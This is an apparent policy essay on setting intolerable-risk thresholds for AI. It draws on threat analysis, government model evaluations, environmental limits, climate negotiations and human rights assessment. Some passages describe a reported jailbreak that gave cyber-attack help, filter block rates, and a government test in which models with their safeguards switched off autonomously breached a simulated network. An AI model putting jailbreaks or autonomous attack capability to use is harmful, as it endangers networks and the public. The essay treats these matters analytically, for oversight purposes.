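Suppose testers find that a model can do much of the work of a cyber attack that would black out a city. A threat analyst would go through the possible attackers and ask what has been holding each of them back. A hostile state may have the skill already but fear retaliation. A criminal gang wants a ransom, and a blackout might bring the police without bringing any money. A lone extremist may want the blackout but not know how to cause one. The model supplies skill, so it makes the most difference to the extremist. With some invented figures:

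| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with it | Added blackouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 0.02 | 50% | 60% | 0.002 |
| Criminal gangs | 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 0.020 |
| Lone extremists | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.049 |

The model adds 0.071 blackouts a year, or about one every 14 years. If each kills 20 people, that is 1.42 expected deaths a year. Agency A tolerates only one, so it would reject the model. If intelligence suggested that extremists would make an attempt every ten years instead of every year, the total would fall to about 0.027 blackouts and 0.54 deaths a year, and Agency A would accept the same model with the same test results.

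The model could also change the number of attempts. People who once gave up on an attack as too difficult may reconsider when help is available, and anyone assessing the risk before the release can only guess how many will.

Events in 2026 showed that cyberattacks do not rise in step with AI capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was still forecasting one, saying that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much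 larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Holding back a company's newest model would have made no difference to the attackers using open models. This bears directly on marginal risk, and a developer's own tests could not have revealed it.

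The agency's information may also be out of date. On 3 November Martin wrote that experts had not seen exploitation rise with the surge in newly discovered flaws, but the NCSC later said that AI-assisted attacks had already been rising for two months. The two statements may be about different things, since the attackers were using old flaws, but outsiders don't have the data to tell.

### Government evaluators

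Britain and the United States have each set up a body that combines this kind of knowledge with tests of AI models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, within the science department. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, including their capabilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology. Companies often let it test models before release. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

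The case for bringing in government specialists is clearest for nuclear weapons. Much of the information needed to judge a model's answer is classified, so company staff usually can't tell whether the model has revealed something dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists tested Claude models and later helped the company build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

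In biology, far more of the science is published in journals. Government specialists can add what they know about past weapons programmes and who has shown interest in them. They can also advise on what is safe to publish, as national security specialists did for the trial with laboratory novices.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum directing federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications, as Raman and colleagues recount, and a separate framework explained how to do so. These prohibitions applied to the government's own uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and did not limit what companies could release. The memorandum also set out plans for voluntary tests of companies' models, including classified tests by the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyber attacks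 and by the nuclear agency for nuclear risks.

The memorandum grew out of an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, less than three months after the memorandum was issued. Trump then told officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. In June 2026, when his administration wanted to restrict a particular frontier model, it used export law.

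### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an employee, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

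The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities". American officials pointed to a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could give users help with cyber attacks. Anthropic disputed this, and Domino and Weedon (2026) note in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the government offered no clear process or standard of evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

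The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. CyberScoop reports that by then Anthropic had trained new filters and CAISI had tested them. Anthropic said the filters would block the techniques in question 99.9% of the time. They would also block harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

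How much protection a 99.9% block rate provides depends on the attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can close an account long before the thousandth attempt. Judging whether attackers have enough patience and accounts to keep trying requires a threat assessment.

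In this episode a government made the final decision about a model, and did so much faster than a legislature could have. But it never stated a threshold, so other companies could not tell what capability or probability of harm would lead to a similar order. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request. Axios describes the result as an "ad hoc" regulatory environment.

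The choice of law also affected which users were restricted. Export controls distinguish foreigners from Americans. If the danger was a jailbreak, nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well.

### Britain's test of OpenAI's models

The British institute usually has a more modest role, checking facts that a company then acts on. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the "Critical" rating for cyber attacks, the highest in OpenAI's own framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model earns that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish,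 given only a broad goal.

The institute then tried three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier simulations the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

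| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of how the model performs on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But the runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all of them were on this one. The institute also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier simulations.

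Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network offered fewer ways in because it was small. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

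The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating. The results fit the second route to "Critical", which is a new attack on a hardened target. A test on one simulated network could not establish the first route, which requires many real systems.

This was an independent check, which most company thresholds never get, but it covered only one of the questions that matter. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within days, and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. OpenAI itself decided that tighter safeguards and vetting some users made a release acceptable. The institute's published results are for the model without those safeguards, so they cannot show whether OpenAI was right.

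The test result also surprised the specialists. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to solve it before 2027. People who understand attackers can still misjudge how fast AI is improving, much as the biologists did.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A few days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement disclosing that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, they had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies did not name any algorithm or reveal their methods.

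On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true, since a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, but readers could not check. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before officials and companies coordinated their statements.

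Telling a government first was reasonable. Publishing the methods immediately would have helped attackers, and the operators of encrypted systems need time to switch to the newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Security researchers handle software flaws similarly, warning whoever can fix them before telling everyone else.

Still, a bank or clinic could not tell from the announcement whether its own records were exposed. Governments that the Americans had not briefed would have had to rely on the public statements, and so would a stakeholder panel. If such a panel had met in November to set a threshold for models that can break cryptography, most of its members would not have known that two companies already had such results.

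### Secrecy and the state's own interests

When a security specialist's estimate rests on secret evidence, the other panel members must either take it on trust or ignore it. In the blackout example, the decision depended on whether extremists would try once a year or once a decade, and the specialist might be the only one who had seen the evidence for that figure.

Intelligence agencies have good reasons for secrecy, because if they reveal how they know something, informants may die and adversaries will change their methods. But secrecy also hides mistakes. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, based on intelligence that the public could not inspect. No stockpiles of these weapons turned up after the invasion, and in 2004 an official inquiry led by Lord Butler found that the dossier had not made clear how thin some of the intelligence was.

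Security agencies may also want the capabilities they are asked to judge. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw in widely used encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. In December 2026 it urged people to move to safer standards, which suggests that defence came first. But for years the agency kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it was using for espionage. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, and the WannaCry attack, which used that tool, disrupted hospitals across England.

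This interest could bias a threshold in either direction. An agency might play down a danger to keep a useful model in development, or exaggerate it so that nobody else gets the model. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, four days before it lifted the order on the company's models. The order concerned foreign nationals, and officials may have needed the model for defence, so this may have been innocent. But an outsider who has not seen the letter or the evidence cannot rule out that officials exaggerated the danger to keep the model from others.

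The third objection is that a security framing gives too much weight to rare catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the debate about dangerous models had concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and choosing targets, where errors can kill civilians. Raman and colleagues cite the paper to explain why they widened their list of risks. Domino and Weedon go further and object to the language of risk itself, because they think it draws attention away from people's rights.

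The criticism is fair when applied to a threshold that covers only weapons of mass destruction. It also exposes a blind spot, since a military specialist is unlikely to propose that the military's own use of AI is an intolerable risk. It is less fair to security experts in general. The NCSC's warnings in November, for example, concerned ordinary attacks on unrepaired systems rather than hypothetical catastrophes.

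### Making secret judgements easier to check

One remedy is to let an independent reviewer see the secret evidence. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outside lawyer, can read classified material and publishes reports on whether the laws are working properly. A similar reviewer for AI could read the full threat assessment, check whether the "once a year" figure follows from the evidence, and tell the panel how far to trust it.

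Such a reviewer would still depend on agencies to hand over everything relevant and on the government to leave her in office. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. Few people have both a security clearance and a good understanding of frontier AI, and some of those who do will have worked for the agencies or companies under review. A fixed term and more than one reviewer would help with the risk of removal, but probably not much with the shortage of qualified, independent people.

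Agencies could also publish summaries. The British institute's account of Zero Energy is a good model. It gave the number of runs, the costs, the missing safeguards and the institute's own setup error, so readers could judge how much the result proved, without revealing how to attack a network. A threat summary could likewise give a range for the number of attempts, the analysts' level of confidence and a date for releasing more. Summaries can leave out doubts, as the Iraq dossier did, so they are worth more when a cleared reviewer has compared them with the originals.

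The third remedy is to separate the people who evaluate models from those who want to use them. The United States did something similar with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it until 1975, and Congress broke up the commission largely because the two jobs conflicted. CAISI is in a comparable position because it is part of the department that issued the June order, and Lutnick said that the work on approving Fable 5 would also "strengthen America's leadership" in AI.

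Britain's institute is better placed in the science department than it would be in GCHQ, but the separation is only partial. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes a partnership between that department and the NCSC to try out frontier models for defending government systems. This makes the department a customer for the models, although defending public services is a much milder conflict of interest than espionage.

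Evaluators need to know what attackers do, so completely separating them from intelligence agencies would be a mistake. Zero Energy would have been a less realistic test without the NCSC's review. It makes more sense to give evaluators and agencies separate budgets and authority but let them share information. The agencies would supply the threat assessment, and the evaluator would publish its findings without their approval, except for details that would help an attacker. If the two disagreed about whether a detail was dangerous, the cleared reviewer could decide.

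## What environmental scientists contribute

Environmental scientists can help threat analysts, who can estimate how often someone will attack a chemical plant but not what the spill would do to a river. Environmental scientists also measure the energy and water that AI uses, and have spent decades setting limits on pollution and warming without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

Raman and colleagues name environmental science among the kinds of expertise needed to set a threshold, but they leave AI's environmental risks out of their own study. They explain briefly that they wanted to limit the study's scope, and they add in a footnote that anyone who calls such a risk intolerable should also examine the common argument that the benefits outweigh it. The first reason is practical, but the second is weaker because people make that argument about most of the risks the study does cover.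 The researchers do want thresholds to count environmental damage alongside deaths and financial losses, so their scheme would cover a cyber attack that poisoned a river but not a data centre that drained one.

### The energy and water that AI uses

Data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. These totals include streaming, card payments and everything else data centres do. AI is the fastest-growing part. Consumption by AI-focused centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

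A United Nations University study puts the 2025 figure lower, at 448 terawatt-hours, but its forecast for 2030 is almost the same, at 945, according to UNRIC's press release *UN Scientists* (2026). The two forecasts are probably not independent, since the IEA had published 945 a year earlier.

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of global emissions from electricity generation. The UN study gives a higher figure, 399 million tonnes for 2030, perhaps because it counts more sources. On either estimate, data centres are a small but growing part of the climate problem.

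Testing a model before release reveals little about this burden. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. According to the UN study, running models after release accounts for 80% to 90% of AI's energy use. The total therefore depends mostly on how many people use a model and for what, and a limit on training would miss most of it.

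Measuring carbon alone can also mislead. According to UNRIC, switching a power supply from coal to bioenergy cuts its carbon footprint by 70% on average, but multiplies its water footprint by more than thirty and its land footprint by a hundred.

Data centres' water use is modest for the United States as a whole. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites an estimate that they consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023 and another 211 billion through the power stations that supply them, together less than 1% of American water consumption. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 79 billion gallons a year, but covers only 472 large data centres. Both estimates attribute most of the water to electricity generation.

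The strain that data centres put on water supplies is local. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiled records for 65 data centres worldwide, most likely large ones. The median centre withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as a large American office building, and the highest user withdrew 3.9 million. Typically, about three quarters of the water evaporated or was otherwise lost from the river basin. Demand on the hottest day can be 3 to 30 times the average, so a town has to build pipes and treatment works for a peak that can't be seen in the annual figure.

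### How small uses exceed a shared limit

Suppose a river basin can supply 100 units of water a year and its residents, farms and factories already use 85. The regulator allows each new site up to 5 units. Ten companies each propose a data centre that needs 2 units, and the regulator approves them all. Total use reaches 105 units, and the basin runs short even though every site complies with the limit.

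The first seven data centres bring total water use to 99, and the eighth takes it over the limit. The eighth uses no more water than the first, so an inspector who looked only at its application would find nothing wrong.

A basin-wide limit would solve this, but someone would then have to share out the 15 spare units. A hydrologist can work out how much water is spare, but not who should get it. The regulator could give 2 units each to the first seven applicants and nothing to the other three, or offer all ten applicants 1.5 units each and tell them to build more efficient centres.

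A recent Utah law tightens permitting for any single data centre expected to consume more than 100 million gallons of water a year, according to Quartz (2026). The median centre in Cooley and Shimabuku's data consumes about 32 million gallons, so four of them on one river would consume about 128 million without any of them reaching that threshold.

Thresholds for AI models can fail in the same way. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.2 expected deaths a year. Agency A tolerates up to one extra expected death from each model, so it accepts all ten, even though together they may add two a year. The total could be lower if the same attackers would have used any of the ten, or higher if several models together can do what none could do alone. Raman and colleagues warn that evaluating models one at a time can understate the danger because it misses what they can do in combination.

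AI models with downloadable weights accumulate much as carbon dioxide does. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will stay in the air for centuries. Similarly, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights have been downloaded, so each dangerous release permanently adds to the number of dangerous models available.

A numerical limit on the total risk from all models would be hard to enforce today. Regulators can't measure that risk the way a utility meters water, and experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of hundreds. But before approving a model, a regulator could at least ask how many others with similar abilities are already in use and what they could do in combination.

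### Towns that set their own limits

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres. According to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, voters favoured limits in 40 of them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

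*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and connects the votes to older campaigns by Black environmental groups, such as those in Memphis that challenged an xAI facility. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. This is impressive organising, but it makes the results weaker evidence of national opinion, because towns are more likely to hold such votes where opposition is already strong.

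Few of the public exercises described earlier gave ordinary people this much power. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of electricity or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. Anyone can check whether a project exceeds these thresholds, which isn't true of most thresholds set by AI companies. But Grove City's water threshold applies to each development separately and is about four times the median data centre's average use, so several data centres could strain a shared supply without any of them exceeding it. A town's ban may also send the developer to a neighbouring town on the same river.

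Voters were deciding where companies may build, and a model trained in the next county is just as dangerous. The votes are evidence that communities can agree on limits to a burden they can see, but they are little evidence of how the same people would judge a small chance of a pandemic.

### Whether a drained river is an AI risk

Someone might object that AI's environmental harms don't belong in a discussion of intolerable AI risk. Carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks. Water shortages and emissions also build up slowly, so governments have time to respond, and energy and water laws already cover them.

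This objection is mostly right about emissions. If a government wants less carbon dioxide, it makes sense to tax or limit it from every source, and a special limit for AI would add little. The objection is less convincing about water. ITIF (2026), which is otherwise optimistic, notes that American water rules are fragmented: federal agencies regulate wastewater quality, each state regulates consumption in its own way, and the rules usually treat power stations' water separately from data centres'. The law may therefore cover each part of the burden without making anyone responsible for the total.

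A slow harm doesn't always leave time to respond either. According to UNRIC, Ireland's data centres used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. The pause can stop new demand, but it doesn't remove existing data centres.

Still, an overused river is a different kind of emergency from an engineered epidemic, and the remedy is usually a better permit rather than a ban on a model. A panel on frontier AI could reasonably leave most questions about electricity and water to utilities and planning authorities, and would need environmental scientists mainly for other work.

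### Damage that a death toll misses

In 1986 a fire broke out at a chemical warehouse near Basel, Switzerland. Water from the fire hoses washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, killing eels for hundreds of kilometres downstream. The fire itself killed nobody, so the disaster would have scored zero on a severity scale that counted only deaths.

A cyber attack on a chemical plant, or a mistake by an AI agent running the plant, could cause a similar spill. An engineer could estimate how much would escape, and an ecologist could then estimate which species it would kill, whether they would return, and what else depended on them. The ecologist's answers might greatly change the estimate of severity, since a river that recovers in three years has suffered a much smaller loss than one whose fish never come back.

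A biological attack can also kill people without infecting them. Someone could use a model's help to spread a disease of wheat or cattle, and people would later die of hunger, probably in countries that import much of their food. A panel of only virologists and security specialists might not count these later deaths. Agency A, for example, would accept a model that added to this danger if nobody had worked out how a failed harvest would lead to deaths.

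Ecosystems also respond unevenly to stress. A forest may survive a drought and a beetle infestation separately but die if they come together. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), an account of expert advice to climate negotiators, describes critical thresholds that appear when several stresses combine. So an estimate based on the average condition of a forest or fishery could be badly wrong for one already under strain.

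These estimates will often be rough because nobody has observed an AI-assisted attack on a harvest. But ecologists can draw on a long record of oil spills, crop diseases and invasive species, which gives them more evidence than criminologists have when they guess how many people would start an epidemic.

### How governments chose a temperature limit

Climate policy is the best-known case of a worldwide limit on a danger that nobody could measure precisely. In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It set no numerical limit, but it stated that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened and economic development should be able to continue.

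The figure of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures predates the convention. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming beyond 2°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. European ministers adopted 2°C as a goal in 1996, and the convention's conference in Cancún did so in 2010. Small island states and the poorest countries thought it was too high, because rising seas would make some of the islands uninhabitable. The Cancún conference also ordered a review that would consider lowering the limit to 1.5°C.

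For the review, more than 70 experts met government delegates between June 2013 and February 2015. Delegates asked about 260 questions. The experts told them that at 2°C of warming, the sea might eventually rise by more than a metre and corals would face a very high risk of mass bleaching. When delegates asked what level of damage was safe, the experts replied that the answer involved a value judgement, and that a village already suffering severe effects might find the existing 0.85°C of warming unsafe. Some participants pointed out that calling forced relocation "adaptation" made little sense to people who would lose their islands.

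The review's report, published in May 2015, described the 2°C limit as a "defence line" to be held firmly, with less warming being better, and rejected the idea of a "guardrail" below which warming is safe. It found the science on 1.5°C "less robust", in the words of a summary by the research institute IISD, but said governments should try to push the line as low as possible. EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015) welcomed this as confirmation of what the vulnerable states had argued for years.

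Good evidence did not automatically reach the negotiators. In June 2015, Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to pass the review's conclusions to the group drafting a new treaty, according to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaigners' account. The vulnerable states kept pressing, and the Marshall Islands helped build a coalition that the EU and the United States joined. That December, the Paris Agreement committed governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

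| Date | Step | Mainly scientific or political |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The convention aims to avoid "dangerous" interference | Political |
| 2010 | Governments adopt 2°C and order a review | Political, citing science |
| 2013–2015 | Experts compare the damage at different temperatures | Scientific |
| May 2015 | The review calls 2°C a defence line | Both |
| December 2015 | The Paris Agreement adds 1.5°C | Political |
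| 2018 | UN climate scientists assess 1.5°C in detail | Scientific |

The most thorough study of the 1.5°C warming limit came three years after governments adopted it. That order was reasonable because the island states' main argument was about how much loss anyone may impose on them, and they could make it without a precise forecast.

Scientists could also translate the temperature limit into a carbon budget, because warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. According to the UNFCCC, for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C, total emissions had to stay within about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 790 billion after allowing for other gases. The budget is a proxy for the danger, as a capability threshold is for AI. Choosing 66% was also a decision about how much risk to tolerate, because it meant accepting up to a one-in-three chance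 of missing the goal, odds no aviation regulator would allow.

The limit has had mixed results. It gave governments and courts a common standard for judging national plans. In 2015 experts told the review that the world was heading for 4°C of warming without new policies, and by late 2025 the UN's estimate under existing policies was about 2.8°C by 2100. Cheaper solar and wind power explain some of that drop, and it is hard to say how much the limit contributed. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, although the goal refers to an average over a longer period. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own contribution and sets no penalty for falling short, much as the Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

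### Whether climate is a good model for AI

Climate scientists worry about tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state and cannot easily return. The Greenland ice sheet, for instance, could start to collapse irreversibly. One could argue that AI has similar points, perhaps where a model can improve itself without help, and that the threshold for intolerable risk should be just below them.

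AI risk differs from climate risk in ways that weaken the comparison. Climate scientists know the physics, have records going back hundreds of thousands of years and can track a single quantity, cumulative emissions. AI researchers have nothing comparable. They also have to account for attackers who look for ways around safeguards. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, while a company can release a much more capable model within months. A diagram that put AI's "tipping point" at some level of capability would be misleading, because nobody knows enough to place it.

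However, governments did not derive the 2°C limit from a tipping point either. The review found that risks grow with every increase in temperature. Its experts thought a tolerable rate of change would be a better guide than a guardrail, partly because living things can adapt to slow warming but not to fast warming. Limiting the rate of change may also suit AI better than looking for tipping points. Hospitals and power companies can repair their systems if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, but may not be able to if several arrive within a few months. The SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit how fast capabilities grow follows similar reasoning.

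AI regulators could most directly copy the procedure used in climate negotiations. Governments chose a provisional number, set a date to review it and let the countries with the most to lose question the scientists in person. They could do all of this for AI without assuming that AI behaves like the climate. The World Commission on Dams also gave people exposed to the risk a prominent place, but unlike the commission, climate negotiators had a standing conference that could act on what they heard.

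### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments adopted a version of environmental law's precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Raman and colleagues take a precautionary view of AI when they recommend erring on the side of safety where data are scarce.

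The climate review shows how precaution can enter a calculation. Its experts said that greater uncertainty should mean a smaller carbon budget. For AI, this would mean setting a stricter capability threshold when estimates of the danger are less certain, even if the best estimate stays the same. Companies would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, since a narrower range of estimates could allow a looser threshold.

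The standard criticism, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed hardest, is that precaution can forbid every option. Delaying a model that finds software flaws might prevent an attack, but it might also leave a flaw in a hospital's software that the model would have found. Either choice risks serious harm, and someone who invokes the principle only against the release ignores the risk of delay. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany closed nuclear reactors as a precaution and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and the added air pollution killed people.

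This is a strong objection to the broadest versions of the principle. The Rio version partly avoids it by requiring cost-effective measures, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which regulators give special weight to the worst outcomes after considering the dangers on both sides. A company can usually stop the harm from a delayed release by releasing the model later, although any deaths in the meantime are permanent. No one can recall an escaped pathogen or published model weights. A panel that adopted the narrower rule would have to know which losses are permanent, and it would have to ask an ecologist about rivers, harvests and species.

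## What human rights experts contribute

Human rights specialists also ask which losses are permanent, but they study losses to people rather than to rivers. Many of these harms are not counted in a death toll, such as a wrongful arrest, an eviction or a job refused because of the applicant's race. The specialists can give a panel a way to judge how serious such harms are and an argument about when other people's gains can justify them.

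### How the UN judges severity

The usual method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles have no legal force of their own. Under them, companies should find out how their work affects people's rights, prevent harm, and help put right any harm they cause. They should also draw on human rights expertise and consult the people at risk.

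Under the Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its irremediability (how hard it would be to restore those people to the position they were in before). A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make permanent. It should also consider likelihood, but give severity more weight.

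Multiplying probability by severity allows a low probability to offset a grave harm. Suppose facial recognition software misidentifies a man, and there is a 1% chance that the police will torture him. The expected harm is one hundredth of a case of torture, which could easily be outweighed by a million customers each losing an hour to a faulty app. Under the Guiding Principles, torture is grave enough to count as a severe harm even if it affects only one person.

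The method is better at ranking harms than at setting a limit. Under the Guiding Principles, a harm's severity is relative to the company's other harms, so every company has a most severe harm, even if that harm is minor. A panel could use scale, scope and irremediability to decide which harms should have a threshold, but it would still have to decide where to set each threshold.

### The Council of Europe's procedure

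The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has turned similar ideas into a procedure for AI. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, drew up an early proposal, and the Council's AI committee adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It is voluntary guidance. A welfare ministry that wanted to screen benefit claims with AI would go through four steps:

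1. The ministry describes what the system is for, how developers built it and where officials will use it. It looks for warning signs, such as claimants who need the money for food, and may conclude that AI is the wrong tool.
2. It works out who could suffer, considers what its own staff are likely to overlook, and chooses a way to consult those people, such as interviews or meetings with claimants' groups.
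3. Using what it has heard, it assesses each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. It plans how to avoid the harms or, failing that, reduce them, and how to compensate people if something still goes wrong. It also decides who is responsible for each measure and how claimants can complain.

The ministry should repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes.

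HUDERIA involves affected people before officials decide how serious the harms are. Officials might regard a six-week payment delay as an inconvenience until a claimant explains that she would miss her rent and lose her flat. She still has no vote on whether the system goes ahead, so her role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Ziosi and colleagues write that frameworks of this kind don't fully specify the dimensions of the assessment, and that organisations have few systematic methods for involving affected people and often don't use them.

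The procedure also suits a ministry better than the developer of a frontier model, because the first step is to describe the setting in which the system will be used. A ministry knows its claimants, but a frontier model might be used for anything from writing poetry to screening asylum claims. The developer could instead assess a few uses in which errors would hurt people most, such as policing, hiring and welfare.

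### Comparing deaths with lost benefits

One hypothetical AI system controls a chemical plant and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100 people. Another screens benefit claims and is certain to wrongly deny benefits to 200,000 people this year, most of them from one minority.

The plant system causes an expected one death a year (0.01 × 100). The benefits system causes no deaths directly, so comparing the two requires deciding how many wrongful denials are as bad as one death.

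| Denials as bad as one death | Benefits system, in equivalent deaths | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | Benefits |
| 200,000 | 1 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | Plant |

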